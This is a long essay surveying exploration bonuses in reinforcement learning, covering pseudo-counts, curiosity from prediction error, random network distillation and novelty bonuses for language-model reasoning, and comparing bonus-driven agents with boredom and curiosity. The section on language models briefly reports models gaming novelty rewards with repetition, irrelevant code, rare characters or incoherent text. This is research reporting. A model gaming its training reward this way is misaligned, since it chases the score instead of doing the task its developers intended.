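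$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If seeing a screen once more raises the probability the model gives it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9 and, with $\beta = 1$, the bonus is about 0.72. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196 and the bonus about 0.07. The bonus shrinks as a screen becomes familiar because each look changes the model less.

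Bellemare and colleagues checked the method on *Freeway*, a game in which the player steers a chicken across a busy road. A scripted player alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero on the first crossing and then grew with the real number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. It stayed well below the true total, which reached 1,285, but pseudo-counts were still higher for common events than for rare ones.

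The method works only if the density model learns more and more slowly. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) had to deal with this condition when it replaced the simple original model with a neural network. If a model always moved one hundredth of the way towards whatever it had just seen, the formula would give a screen that makes up 2% of the agent's experience a pseudo-count of about 2, even after the agent had seen it thousands of times, so the bonus would never fade.

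Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.05 for one with a pseudo-count of 1. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Bellemare and colleagues also proved that information gain, here the amount by which a screen changes the density model's beliefs about which screens are likely, is never more than $1/\hat{N}$. A count bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$ shrinks more slowly, so it keeps rewarding visits after the agent has nearly stopped learning from them. They see this as an advantage, because earlier theoretical work had shown that bonuses that shrink as fast as $1/N$ produce too little exploration to guarantee near-optimal behaviour.

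### Predicting what happens next

To compute a prediction-error bonus, the algorithm trains a forward model to predict the next observation from the current observation and the agent's action. The bonus is larger when the prediction is worse, and it doesn't depend on counts. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent this way in 1991.

It is hard to decide what the model should predict. A model that predicts every pixel of a camera image will fail for reasons that don't matter to the agent. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps receiving a bonus for watching leaves that don't affect it.

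They wanted the model to predict only what the agent can control or what can affect the agent. Their algorithm stores an encoder, which compresses an image into a list of 288 numbers, and two models that work with those lists. At each step it does the following:

1. The encoder turns the images before and after the action into two lists, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. The forward model receives the first list and the action $a_t$, and predicts the second list. Its prediction is $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$.
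3. The agent receives a bonus proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and the truth:

$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\big\|^2$$

4. An inverse model receives both lists and guesses which action the agent took.
5. The algorithm adjusts the forward model to predict better, and the inverse model and encoder to guess the action better.

Here $\eta$ is a scaling factor, like $\beta$. The fourth step keeps the leaves out of the encoding. The encoder learns features that help the inverse model identify the action, and a leaf's position doesn't help with that, so the encoder isn't trained to record it.

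The bonus fades as the forward model learns what an action leads to, whether or not the agent has been to the place before. A new corridor that works like all the others therefore yields little bonus, while a familiar spot where the result is random can keep yielding one indefinitely if the encoder records the result. The filter removes randomness unrelated to the agent's actions, but it may not remove randomness that the agent causes. If one of the actions is to toss a coin, a coin that has changed sides is good evidence that the agent tossed it, so the encoder has a reason to record which side is up.

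With this bonus and no reward from the game, Pathak and colleagues' agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch.

### Predicting a random network

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an algorithm that sets up a neural network with random settings and never changes it. This target network turns an observation $x$ into a list of numbers, $f(x)$, which is meaningless but always the same for the same observation. A second network, the predictor, learns to produce the same list rather than to predict what happens next.

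After each action, the algorithm feeds the new observation $x$ to both networks, gives the agent a bonus equal to their squared difference, $\|\hat{f}(x)-f(x)\|^2$, and trains the predictor a little to reduce it. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so when an observation is like those the agent has often met, the predictor matches the target closely and the bonus is small.

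Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The predictor may have trained on too few similar cases, the outcome may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to get it right, or training may fail to find the best fit. Only the shortage of similar cases is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation removes randomness, because its target always gives the same output for the same input. It also removes the problem of missing information or capacity, because engineers can choose a predictor able to copy the target.

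"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" tests prediction error as a measure of novelty on images of handwritten digits. It trains a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit, and measures the predictor's error on new examples of that digit. The more examples of that digit the predictor has trained on, the smaller the error.

The bonus in random network distillation is a prediction error, but it behaves like a count. In the terms that Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues use in *Merits of Curiosity*, it rewards novelty and not surprise. The predictor receives only the present observation, so unlike a forward model, it cannot detect that a familiar observation has appeared at an unexpected moment.

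The bonus is a distance between the outputs of two networks, so its size, unlike a count, has no fixed meaning. Burda and colleagues therefore divide it by a running estimate of how much the agent's bonus totals vary. In *Montezuma's Revenge* their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for the same learning method without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. The same agent averaged 400 with a bonus based on a forward model instead.

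### A room, a screen and a coin

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and an agent has spent 4,000 steps with each of three things: a room that always looks the same, a screen that shows one of 1,000 equally likely images at each step, and a fair coin that is tossed at each step and seen as 0 or 1.

| Bonus after 4,000 steps | Unchanging room | Screen with 1,000 images | Coin shown as 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
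| Count-based, $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 0.016 | about 0.5 | 0.022 |
| Squared error of a forward model | close to 0 | stays high | 0.25 for ever |
| Random network distillation | close to 0 | falls as the images become familiar | close to 0 |

The room has a count of 4,000, so its count-based bonus is $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.016. If each image on the screen is a separate state, each has come up about four times and has a bonus of about $1/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.5. The agent would need about four million views of the screen to bring that bonus down to the room's level. Each side of the coin has come up about 2,000 times, so its bonus is about 0.022.

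These figures depend on how an engineer defines a state, and the formula doesn't determine which definition is right. If "standing in front of the screen" were one state, the agent would earn a bonus of 0.016 there, the same as in the room.

The forward model can't learn to predict a fair coin. If the two results are coded as 0 and 1, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Random network distillation has an easier problem, because the predictor doesn't have to predict which side will come up. It only has to match the target's output for the side observed, and there are just two outputs to learn.

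The coin is a small version of the noisy TV, whose endless unpredictable images can keep an agent with a forward-model bonus watching. One remedy is to subtract the part of the error that training can't remove. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to estimate how much error each kind of step will still have when learning is over, and reward the agent only for error above that estimate. For the coin, the current and final errors are both 0.25, so the bonus is zero. In a grid world with random elements, the forward model learned faster and became more accurate with this bonus than with plain prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation. The bonus is closer to a reward for learning, since an agent gets it only where its model can still improve.

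### What the formulas leave out

The formulas for count-based and prediction-error bonuses contain counts, probabilities, lists of features and network outputs, but no term for what the agent is trying to find out.

If an agent with a count-based bonus were in the position of the man who lost his detective novel with forty pages to go, it would get a bonus of 1 for opening the last chapter, and the same bonus for opening any other chapter it had never opened, in any book in the shop. If someone told the man the murderer's name, he would no longer need the book, but telling the agent would not change its bonus for the last chapter, because the chapter's count would still be zero.

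Ady and colleagues describe what is missing with the philosopher Ilhan Inan's term "inostensible concept", which means a concept of something one does not know, such as "whoever committed the murder". The reader builds it from things he does know, such as what a murder is and who was in the house. It lets him think about the murderer without knowing who it is, and recognise the answer wherever he finds it, on the last page or in a conversation with someone who has read the book.

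Prediction-error bonuses come closer to having such a target, since a forward model predicts something in particular, the next observation. But it does so at every step, whatever the agent has come across, and the agent receives a reward when the prediction is wrong. A person who wants to know how a coin landed looks at it and is satisfied, whereas an agent with a forward-model bonus receives 0.25 when it looks and another 0.25 after the next toss.

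Pathak and colleagues illustrate their idea of curiosity with the French word *flâneur*, quoting a definition of it as a "deliberately aimless pedestrian". This fits the bored customer who picks up whatever has a striking cover much better than it fits the man looking for his last chapter.

Pseudo-counts, forward models and random network distillation compute the bonus from an observation that the agent has already made. The agent learns which actions have tended to lead to bonuses and repeats them. Small environments are a partial exception, because a table of counts for every action in every state lets the agent look up the bonus before it moves. But the table records only how often the agent has tried an action, not what it would find. Whether a reward that comes after the observation can direct a search is a separate question.

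### Bonuses in the training of language models

All of these methods, or close relatives of them, were still in use in 2026. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) calls random network distillation widely used and takes it as the baseline for a new method. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) revises random network distillation by drawing the target's output from a normal distribution, so that the bonus converges in a way that can be analysed. The newest use of these methods is in training large language models to reason.

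In this kind of training, a model writes out its reasoning on a problem, often in mathematics, and gives a final answer. It receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that did better than the group's average. When every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. The model also tends to narrow the range of answers it gives. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that over a long training run a model solved fewer of its training questions than the untrained model did with the same number of attempts. It was giving fewer different answers, even to questions it had not yet solved.

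There are far too many possible texts to count visits to each, so Song and colleagues count only final answers. Their models gave, on average, fewer than 50 different answers per question. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is $1/\sqrt{N(x,a)}$, up to a maximum of 1. The bonus changes only how the model reasons, not which final answer it then writes, to keep the model from earning the bonus by attaching odd answers to ordinary reasoning.

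The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve their results on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that it rewarded repeated mistakes. One attempt is enough to establish that an answer to a mathematics question is wrong, but the formula still gives 0.71 for the second attempt and 0.58 for the third. The difference between novelty and an open question mattered in practice here, because the models could still earn a fairly high bonus for answering 42 after the question "is it 42?" was closed.

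One remedy was to subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus for an answer is positive only while the model has given that answer fewer than four times, and it becomes a penalty after more than four. In tests on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, this version beat ordinary GRPO on nearly all measures across several sets of competition problems.

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) adapts random network distillation to language models. A bonus for each word would favour long answers, because the predictor would get less training on late passages, which only long answers have, and the bonus there would stay high. The paper's two small networks therefore take a whole question and answer as input, and the model gets one bonus per answer. Only wrong answers receive it, because correct ones already earn a reward. The algorithm adds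 the bonus after comparing the answers within each group, so that a low bonus can't cause a good answer to be scored as a bad one.

The gain was largest on the hardest of three training tasks, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a given total. Average accuracy on that task over five runs rose from 0.387 to 0.474, with a spread of about 0.05 between runs. On primary-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 0.808 to 0.825. On a 2024 competition for secondary-school students, it rose from 0.30 to 0.367, a difference of two questions out of 30, which Gao and colleagues report as a 22% improvement.

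A third design recovers a count without a density model. Each time the model reaches some point in its reasoning, the algorithm pairs that point with a list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict them. If a point has come up $n$ times with different flips, the network's best prediction is the average of those flips. The average square of its outputs is then 1 after one visit and about $1/n$ after $n$ visits, which yields the count. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 20 flips at a time to train a model with seven billion parameters. Adding the bonus to DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 42.2% to 44.9%.

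Zhang and colleagues had to restrict the bonus to its highest values within each answer, discard isolated peaks, and remove it for pointless repetition, irrelevant program code and rare characters that the model writes only because they are rewarded. All of these are new by the formula's measure, so only the filters distinguish them from a new idea.

The problem is worse for methods that define novelty as improbable wording. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a "curiosity" bonus based on how improbable its answer is under its own probabilities, and caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that a model can raise such a score by writing incoherently. The survey also reports that nobody has compared the bonuses on a shared benchmark, so the gains reported in separate papers are weak evidence of which bonus works best.

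In the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to calling these methods curious. They argue that a bonus for surprising wording tracks how varied the model's output is, but gives the model no insight into how the world responds to its actions, "because the question is never asked". They would reserve "curious" for systems that predict their environment, keep improving those predictions, and choose actions by how much they expect to learn from them.

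The objection is strong for agents that work with software, laboratory equipment or the web, where there is an outside world to predict. It is less clear for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues note that when a language model adds a word to its reasoning, the next state is the old text plus that word. A forward model would have nothing to learn, and its bonus would be zero from the start. The only thing left to find out is which answers are correct, and a count of past answers is a rough guide to that. The count records where the model has already looked, which helps it find a solution, but it gives the same bonus for every untried answer.

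## Do these agents behave as if they were relieving boredom?

Agents trained on a novelty bonus can look like bored people. They fiddle with things unrelated to the task, drop most of them after a while, and sometimes find one they never drop. Most of the famous examples come from two 2018 papers by overlapping groups of researchers. Later methods have removed some of this behaviour, so part of it came from particular bonus formulas.

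### Playing without the score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with a prediction-error bonus as the only reward.

Burda and colleagues also removed a less obvious hint. Most algorithms stop adding up rewards when the player dies, which by itself can give an agent a reason to survive. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent rewarded 1 for every step it stays alive would score well without an exploration bonus. The researchers therefore kept adding up rewards after each death, so that dying only sent the agent back to the start of the game and was "to be avoided only if it is boring".

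An agent has seen the start of a game more often than any other part and predicts it best, so it earns little bonus there. In *Breakout*, the wall becomes less familiar with each brick the agent removes, and losing the last life brings the full wall back. The agents learned to keep the ball in play and scored points as a by-product.

Agents using one way of encoding the screen scored higher than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When bonus-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached a limit and began changing the background colours at random.

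These scores depend on the games as well as on the agents. Designers usually build games so that playing well leads to something new, and Burda and colleagues suggest this is why a bonus for unpredictability often goes with a high score. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the agents did worse than a random player.

### The television in the maze

The noisy TV began as a thought experiment. Once a forward model has learned all it can, the average surprise from an action equals the entropy of the outcome, which is the remaining uncertainty about it in bits. A door that always opens gives 0 bits, while a button that puts one of 1,000 equally likely pictures on a screen gives about 10 bits at every press. An agent rewarded for surprise should therefore keep pressing the button.

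Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from the start. Agents that received only this reward never found the room, while agents that also received the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Because the goal reward drew these agents away from the screen, the experiment does not show what an agent with only the bonus would have done.

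A similar problem turned up by accident in *Montezuma's Revenge*. To stop agents from memorizing a fixed series of moves, researchers often make the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will take it into the next room. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues report that an agent with a forward-model bonus went back and forth between two rooms, repeatedly collecting a small bonus for the unpredictable crossing.

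A bored person flicking through television channels behaves similarly, but she soon finds random pictures dull and eventually turns the television off. The forward-model agent has no such reason to stop.

Researchers have since found several ways around the problem. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) links the television to another case, in which agents in a simulated maze kept firing a weapon. Its algorithm stores views in a memory and gives a bonus for a new view only if it is many steps away from the stored ones. The view just after a shot is one step from the view just before it, so firing earns no bonus, and by the same reasoning changing the channel shouldn't either.

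Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward the agent for improving its predictions rather than for prediction error. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the error would have been before the latest round of training. The bonus is the logarithm of the old error minus the logarithm of the new one. If training cuts the error in a new corridor from 0.4 to 0.1, the bonus is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. On a screen of random pictures, training doesn't reduce the error, so the bonus is zero. In noisy versions of a 3D maze and of Atari games, their agent explored more and scored higher than agents with other recent bonuses. They still consider it an open problem to make exploration robust to noisy TVs.

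Another solution is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. In a new corridor, the models make different predictions. On a random screen, they all learn to predict the average picture, so they agree even though they are all wrong. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested bonuses of this kind in three grid-world tasks that included a television triggered by the agent's own actions. Agents with these bonuses kept solving the tasks throughout training, while the success of agents without a group of models fell to nearly zero. Random network distillation was among the methods that failed, probably because a screen that keeps producing new images, unlike the two sides of a coin, never becomes familiar enough for the bonus to fade.

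An agent that can't leave the television is therefore a product of certain bonuses, and its behaviour says little about bonus-driven agents in general.

### Jumping over skulls

When Burda and colleagues trained agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* on the random network distillation bonus alone, the agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. The score rose for a while, because an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach new rooms, and then became erratic. After an agent had picked up the same objects many times, the bonus for picking them up was small and the agent had no reason to continue.

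During one episode of play, the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, got past a difficult obstacle or picked something up. It jumped highest when the agent reached a torch it had never handled.

Agents that received both the score and the bonus often spent their time around dangerous objects after they had collected all the points they could reliably get. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, *Pitfall!*.

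Burda and colleagues suggest that the agent does this because it is difficult to be right next to a skull without dying, so its past experience contains few such moments and the predictor still makes large errors on them. A person who did the same would seem to be looking for thrills, like the students who gave themselves electric shocks while they waited, but this explanation of the agent is simpler. If it is right, danger matters only because it makes a situation rare, and a safe corner that was equally hard to reach would produce the same bonus.

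The jumping starts when there are no more points to get because the agent maximizes the sum of points and bonuses. Once the points run out, small bonuses that were there all along determine what it does. This timing also looks like boredom, but the bonus does not grow when the points run out.

### Changing only the bonus

Video games differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its bonus. Two sets of simulations addressed this by using much simpler worlds and giving every agent the same learning method.

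Gruaz and colleagues generated worlds of 100 states, made up of corridors and rooms. Some rooms are easy to enter and hard to leave, which they compare to scrolling on a phone. Others connect directly to many distant places, like an airport. In a third kind, an action leads to a random neighbouring state. Every agent built a table of how often each action had led to each state and used it to plan ahead. The agents differed in which of six rewards they received.

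In worlds with one room of each kind, agents that chose actions at random spent most of their 10,000 steps in the room that is hard to leave. Agents with a surprise bonus eventually spent a large share of their time in the random room. Agents with an information-gain bonus explored well at first and then drifted towards choosing at random. Once their model was accurate, no action earned any bonus, so none was better than another.

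Agents with a novelty bonus soon spread their visits almost evenly over the whole world. Gruaz and colleagues base novelty on the share of all visits that went to a state, so a state's novelty recovers while the agent is elsewhere, which doesn't happen with a count-based bonus. If an agent spends 10 of its first 100 steps in a state, that state's novelty is about 3.3 bits. If it then spends 900 steps in other places, the share falls to 1% and the novelty rises to about 6.6 bits. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ would have stayed at 0.32 the whole time. The agent therefore keeps revisiting the entire world, and of all the patterns in these simulations, this one looks most like restlessness.

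The rewards were harder to tell apart than the behaviours they produced. Gruaz and colleagues also let an agent wander at random and computed all six rewards at every step. During learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, but only surprise keeps an agent in the random room after it has learned how the room works.

In the doctoral thesis *Specific Machine Curiosity*, Ady (2023) used a world with a single state and three actions. One action always gives a reward of 0. Another gives a random reward between −1 and 1. The third gives a reward that rises and falls smoothly between −1 and 1 in a cycle of about 6,300 steps. Ady calls such problems Curiosity Bandits. The agents all learned to predict reward and chose actions in the same way, and differed only in what they tried to collect.

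| What the agent collected | What it tended to choose |
|---|---|
| The reward itself, with no bonus | The wave; when the wave was negative, the constant action more than the random one |
| The size of its prediction error | The random action |
| The signed error, positive when reward beats the prediction | The wave near its peaks and the constant action near its troughs |
| Learning progress, the recent fall in its error | The constant action, with brief switches to the wave at peaks and troughs |
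| Error that is large compared with its usual variation | The constant action on either side of each trough, the wave on either side of each peak |

Only the agent rewarded for error chose the most varied signal. The agent rewarded for learning progress mostly chose the action whose result never changes, which a bored person would be unlikely to do. It did so because its estimate of that action's value kept moving towards the correct figure in ever smaller steps, and each step counted as progress.

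A second study in the thesis, by Ady and several colleagues, shows that the bonus alone doesn't determine behaviour. At each step the agent chose one of four signals to observe. One was constant, two were pure noise around a fixed average, and one drifted slowly, so there was always more to learn about it. An efficient learner would soon stop observing the constant signal, stop observing the noisy ones once it knew their averages, and then mostly observe the drifting one.

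One of the bonuses in this study was the amount by which the agent's estimate had just changed. When the agent had a fixed learning rate, this bonus drew it to the noisy signals, because noise keeps moving the estimates. When the agent could lower its learning rate for signals whose errors cancelled out, the same bonus drew it to the drifting signal, which it could still learn about. Its average error was then 0.108, the lowest of the bonuses compared, against 0.292 for an agent whose bonus was squared error.

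### Four marks of diversive exploration

Berlyne used "diversive" for exploration that starts when an animal has too little stimulation and stops when it has had enough. The animal isn't looking for anything in particular, so anything stimulating enough will do. The term therefore implies more than an attraction to new or unpredictable things.

Bonus-driven agents don't search for anything in particular. Their formulas don't specify a target, and their behaviour is consistent with this. The agents in *Montezuma's Revenge* went from skulls to laser gates to disappearing bridges, with no preference between things that were equally rare. Even when an agent travels a long way to a particular room, it goes because visits to that region have earned bonuses, and it will go somewhere else as soon as another region offers more.

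These agents also accept almost any source of stimulation, but their formulas define stimulation more narrowly than Berlyne did, so they ignore much of what a bored person would enjoy. A panel of lights flashing in a pattern that repeats every two seconds would relieve a bored person's monotony for at least a few minutes. A forward-model agent would learn the pattern and then get no bonus from it, however bright the lights were. A count-based agent would get the same bonus for the panel as for an unvisited stretch of bare corridor.

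The agents do not need a shortage of stimulation to start exploring. Their bonuses are largest at the beginning of training, when everything is new, and shrink as things become familiar, whereas boredom grows with familiarity. Suppose one agent spends 1,000 steps in an empty room, another spends 1,000 steps at a fairground, and both then find the same unopened door. On Berlyne's account, an animal coming from the empty room should be more eager to go through it. A count-based agent would get a bonus of 1 in either case.

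Random network distillation could produce a weak version of this effect because it divides each bonus by a running estimate that can change. If a dull stretch lowered this estimate from 5 to 1, a raw bonus of 0.5 would be scaled to 0.5 instead of 0.1. The agent would respond more strongly to a small novelty after monotony. The size of this effect depends on how quickly the running estimate discounts older data.

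Of the signs of relieving boredom, the one bonus-driven agents most clearly lack is stopping when they have enough stimulation. They maximize a sum that has no term for satiation, so more bonus is always better. An agent that already gets a surprise bonus of 10 bits per step would move to a screen that gives 12. Berlyne thought that too much stimulation overwhelms an animal, but no amount of surprise would make this agent retreat.

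Some bonuses have diminishing returns. Joseph and colleagues train agents that plan about 15 steps ahead, and they reduce the bonus for each step by whatever earlier steps in the plan already cover. A plan that passes the same uncertain junction twice therefore receives little bonus for the second pass. But a different source of uncertainty still gets its full bonus, however much the plan has already collected.

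A bonus-driven agent stops exploring only when it has nothing left to discover. The information-gain agents of Gruaz and colleagues began to choose at random once they had learned the whole environment. A person in that position, with no reason to prefer one option to another, would be as bored as possible.

### Designs that come closer to boredom

Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991) describes a controller that earns reward where its model predicts badly. This kind of controller needs no separate mechanism for boredom, because it earns no reward where the model predicts well and so leaves familiar situations.

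As Ady recounts, Schmidhuber pointed out in another paper that year that such a controller could get stuck in places that are random, and he suggested rewarding the change in the model's confidence in its predictions. This change is zero both for patterns the model has mastered and for noise it can't learn, so the controller has no reason to stay with either. People are also bored by monotony and randomness, so this version better models what bores them. But boredom in this design is only an absence of reward, and a long dull period does not make the next new thing more valuable.

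Richard Sutton's exploration bonus of 1990, which he used in a program named Dyna-Q+, adds something that grows with time. In its usual form the bonus for an action is

$$\kappa\sqrt{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state, and $\kappa$ is a small weight. Suppose that $\kappa$ is 0.01 and that an agent has two actions. One reliably gives a reward of 0.2, and the other gave nothing when the agent last tried it. After 100 steps the bonus for the neglected action is 0.1, and after 400 steps it reaches 0.2. If the agent looks only at the next reward, it will try the neglected action at about that point. Trying it sets $\tau$ back to zero, and the bonus starts to grow again.

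The bonus is meant to help the agent notice changes, since an action that was useless 400 steps ago may have become useful. Ady classes it as a reward for expected error because old knowledge is more likely to be wrong. In one of Sutton's demonstrations, a shorter route opened in a maze after the agents had learned a longer one. Agents without the bonus kept to the old route, while the agent with the bonus found the new one.

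The bonus creates a drive that, like boredom, builds up over time and goes away when the agent does something different. The bonus is also available before the agent acts, so the agent can plan a trip to a place it has neglected. But the bonus depends on how much time has passed, not on how dull that time was. An agent that has visited 1,000 exciting places gets the same bonus for a door it has not opened in 1,000 steps as an agent that has spent those steps in one room. The bonus for everything the agent is not doing also keeps growing, so the agent is never satisfied.

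To get that point, a designer has to put a preferred level of stimulation into the reward. The idea comes from psychology. Ady describes a longstanding view that curiosity keeps arousal at an intermediate level, and links it to Berlyne's discussion of the Wundt curve, on which stimulation is most pleasant in moderate amounts. The simplest version is a penalty for missing a target:

$$r_t = -(x_t - x^*)^2$$

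Here $x_t$ is the surprise at step $t$ and $x^*$ is the preferred level. If the preferred level is 3 bits, the agent receives a reward of −9 for watching a blank wall, −4 for a fair coin and 0 for an eight-sided die. The screen with 1,000 pictures gives about 10 bits of surprise, so its reward is roughly −49. This agent therefore prefers the die to the other three, and the wall to the screen.

This version still doesn't account for the agent's recent stimulation. A bored person tolerates stimulation that she would avoid after a hectic day, so a closer model would track the agent's recent average and reward it for bringing that average nearer to the preferred level. Models of hunger and thirst have used the same principle, including one that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin published in 2014, which defines reward as a reduction in the distance from a set point.

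Suppose that the preferred level is again 3 bits and that each step moves the average one hundredth of the way towards the latest surprise. After a dull stretch, when the average is 1 bit, one look at the television raises it to about 1.09 and gives a reward of 0.09. After a lively stretch, when the average is 4 bits, the same look raises it to about 4.06 and gives a penalty of 0.06. An agent built this way would show all four marks: it would start looking for stimulation when it had too little, take it from any source, seek nothing in particular, and stop when it had enough.

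### Behaviour, function and feeling

The usual bonus-driven agents can be called "diversive" because of how they search, but not because of when they start or stop. Their exploration has no particular object, and one source of bonus can replace another, but it does not begin in response to monotony or end when the agent has had enough. "Novelty-seeking" or "surprise-seeking" is more accurate, because these terms describe what the bonus measures without implying that the agent lacks something.

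The function of boredom is easier to compare, since a bonus and boredom can have similar effects for different reasons. A fading bonus makes an agent leave a place that has nothing more to offer, as boredom does for an animal. Gruaz and colleagues tested one benefit of this by adding a reward to the environment after 2,000 steps without signaling it to the agent. Agents with a novelty bonus found it fastest because they had never settled in one area. Agents with an information-gain bonus did better when the reward was there from the start or when the researchers told the agent where it was.

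The other half of Berlyne's account has no counterpart in these agents. He held that stimulation is good for an animal even if the animal learns nothing from it. These agents use stimulation only to find reward or learn about the environment. An agent that sought only a moderate level of stimulation would often stop exploring before it found a distant reward, which is a good reason not to build one for that task.

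An agent's behaviour can't show whether a low bonus is unpleasant for it, as boredom is for people. In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every action by the same amount, $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 if $\gamma$ is 0.99, so the agent's preferences don't change. An agent that gets 0 in a dull room and 1 in an interesting one therefore behaves just like an agent that gets −1 in the dull room and 0 in the interesting one, even if the first is only missing a pleasure and the second is suffering.

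Whether rewards are negative or positive does matter if the agent can end the episode. Burda and colleagues note that an agent with negative rewards will try to finish as quickly as possible, whereas one with positive rewards has a reason to keep going. A designer could use this to make an agent that quits when a situation is dull. But the agent would quit because the designer had set the reward for a dull room below zero, and that choice is no evidence that the agent feels anything there.

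## Can a bonus by itself produce specific curiosity?

A bonus-driven agent explores without looking for anything in particular. That may be a limit of bonuses in general, or it may come from particular formulas and go away with better ones, as getting stuck at the noisy TV does. Telling which is true requires knowing what an agent with specific curiosity would do. Ady and colleagues surveyed research on curiosity in people and animals and identified five properties that such an agent should have.

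### Five properties

A person with specific curiosity looks for one particular piece of missing information. She does things she expects will provide it, even if they bring her nothing else. Ady and colleagues cite an experiment in which Polman and colleagues put a trivia question beside a lift, with a note that the answer was in the stairwell. More people then took the stairs.

A reader's curiosity about how the hero escaped ends once she has the answer. This separates it from a desire for ordinary rewards. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it again, but the reader doesn't go back to the page to learn the answer a second time. Researchers have seldom tested this directly. In one experiment, Wiggin and colleagues showed everyone a blurred picture, then showed only some people the sharp version. Those who never saw the sharp version reported more curiosity afterwards.

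People also choose to become curious, which Ady and colleagues call voluntary exposure. Readers buy mystery novels because they expect to be kept guessing. They come to like the kind of situation that raises a question, but the answer is never in that same situation. A reader who notices the butler behaving oddly in chapter three has to read on to learn why.

Specific curiosity is also transient, meaning it lapses when something distracts the person. Golman and colleagues gave people difficult puzzles and then, either immediately or 24 hours later, offered the solutions to those who failed. People who got the offer immediately were more willing to work for the solution.

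The last property is coherent long-term learning. People tend to be curious about things that connect with what they already know, so over the years their curiosity builds up their knowledge of a subject. Consistent with this, Berlyne found that people most wanted answers about the animals they knew best.

Psychologists also attribute other features to specific curiosity, such as its intensity and the disappointment that often follows the answer. Ady and colleagues picked the five that they thought would be most useful to a learner, so a machine could lack one of them and still be curious to some degree.

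### The case against bonuses

In *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022) call the behaviour that bonuses produce "conceptually unlike curiosity", because rewarding an agent for reaching a situation encourages it to go back there. By contrast, a person who can see only part of the writing on a mug turns the mug instead of continuing to look at the same side.

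Part of the trouble is that the bonus for a new state comes only after the agent has entered it. The agent therefore learns to return to places that were recently new, and relies on something else, usually an occasional random action, to reach a place for the first time. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2018) calls this reactive exploration. In active exploration, the agent instead works out beforehand which actions would lead to something new.

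Agents also lose track of promising places. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, named this problem detachment and illustrated it with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. Suppose it enters the west maze first and explores half of it, using up the bonuses there. Then a random action takes it into the east maze, where it follows the bonuses to the end. The unexplored half of the west maze still has all its bonuses, but the way there leads through the explored half, where almost none remain. The agent's neural network has probably also forgotten the route, since training on one maze tends to overwrite what it learned in the other. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, adds that it is hard to keep an accurate value for a distant place that the agent no longer visits.

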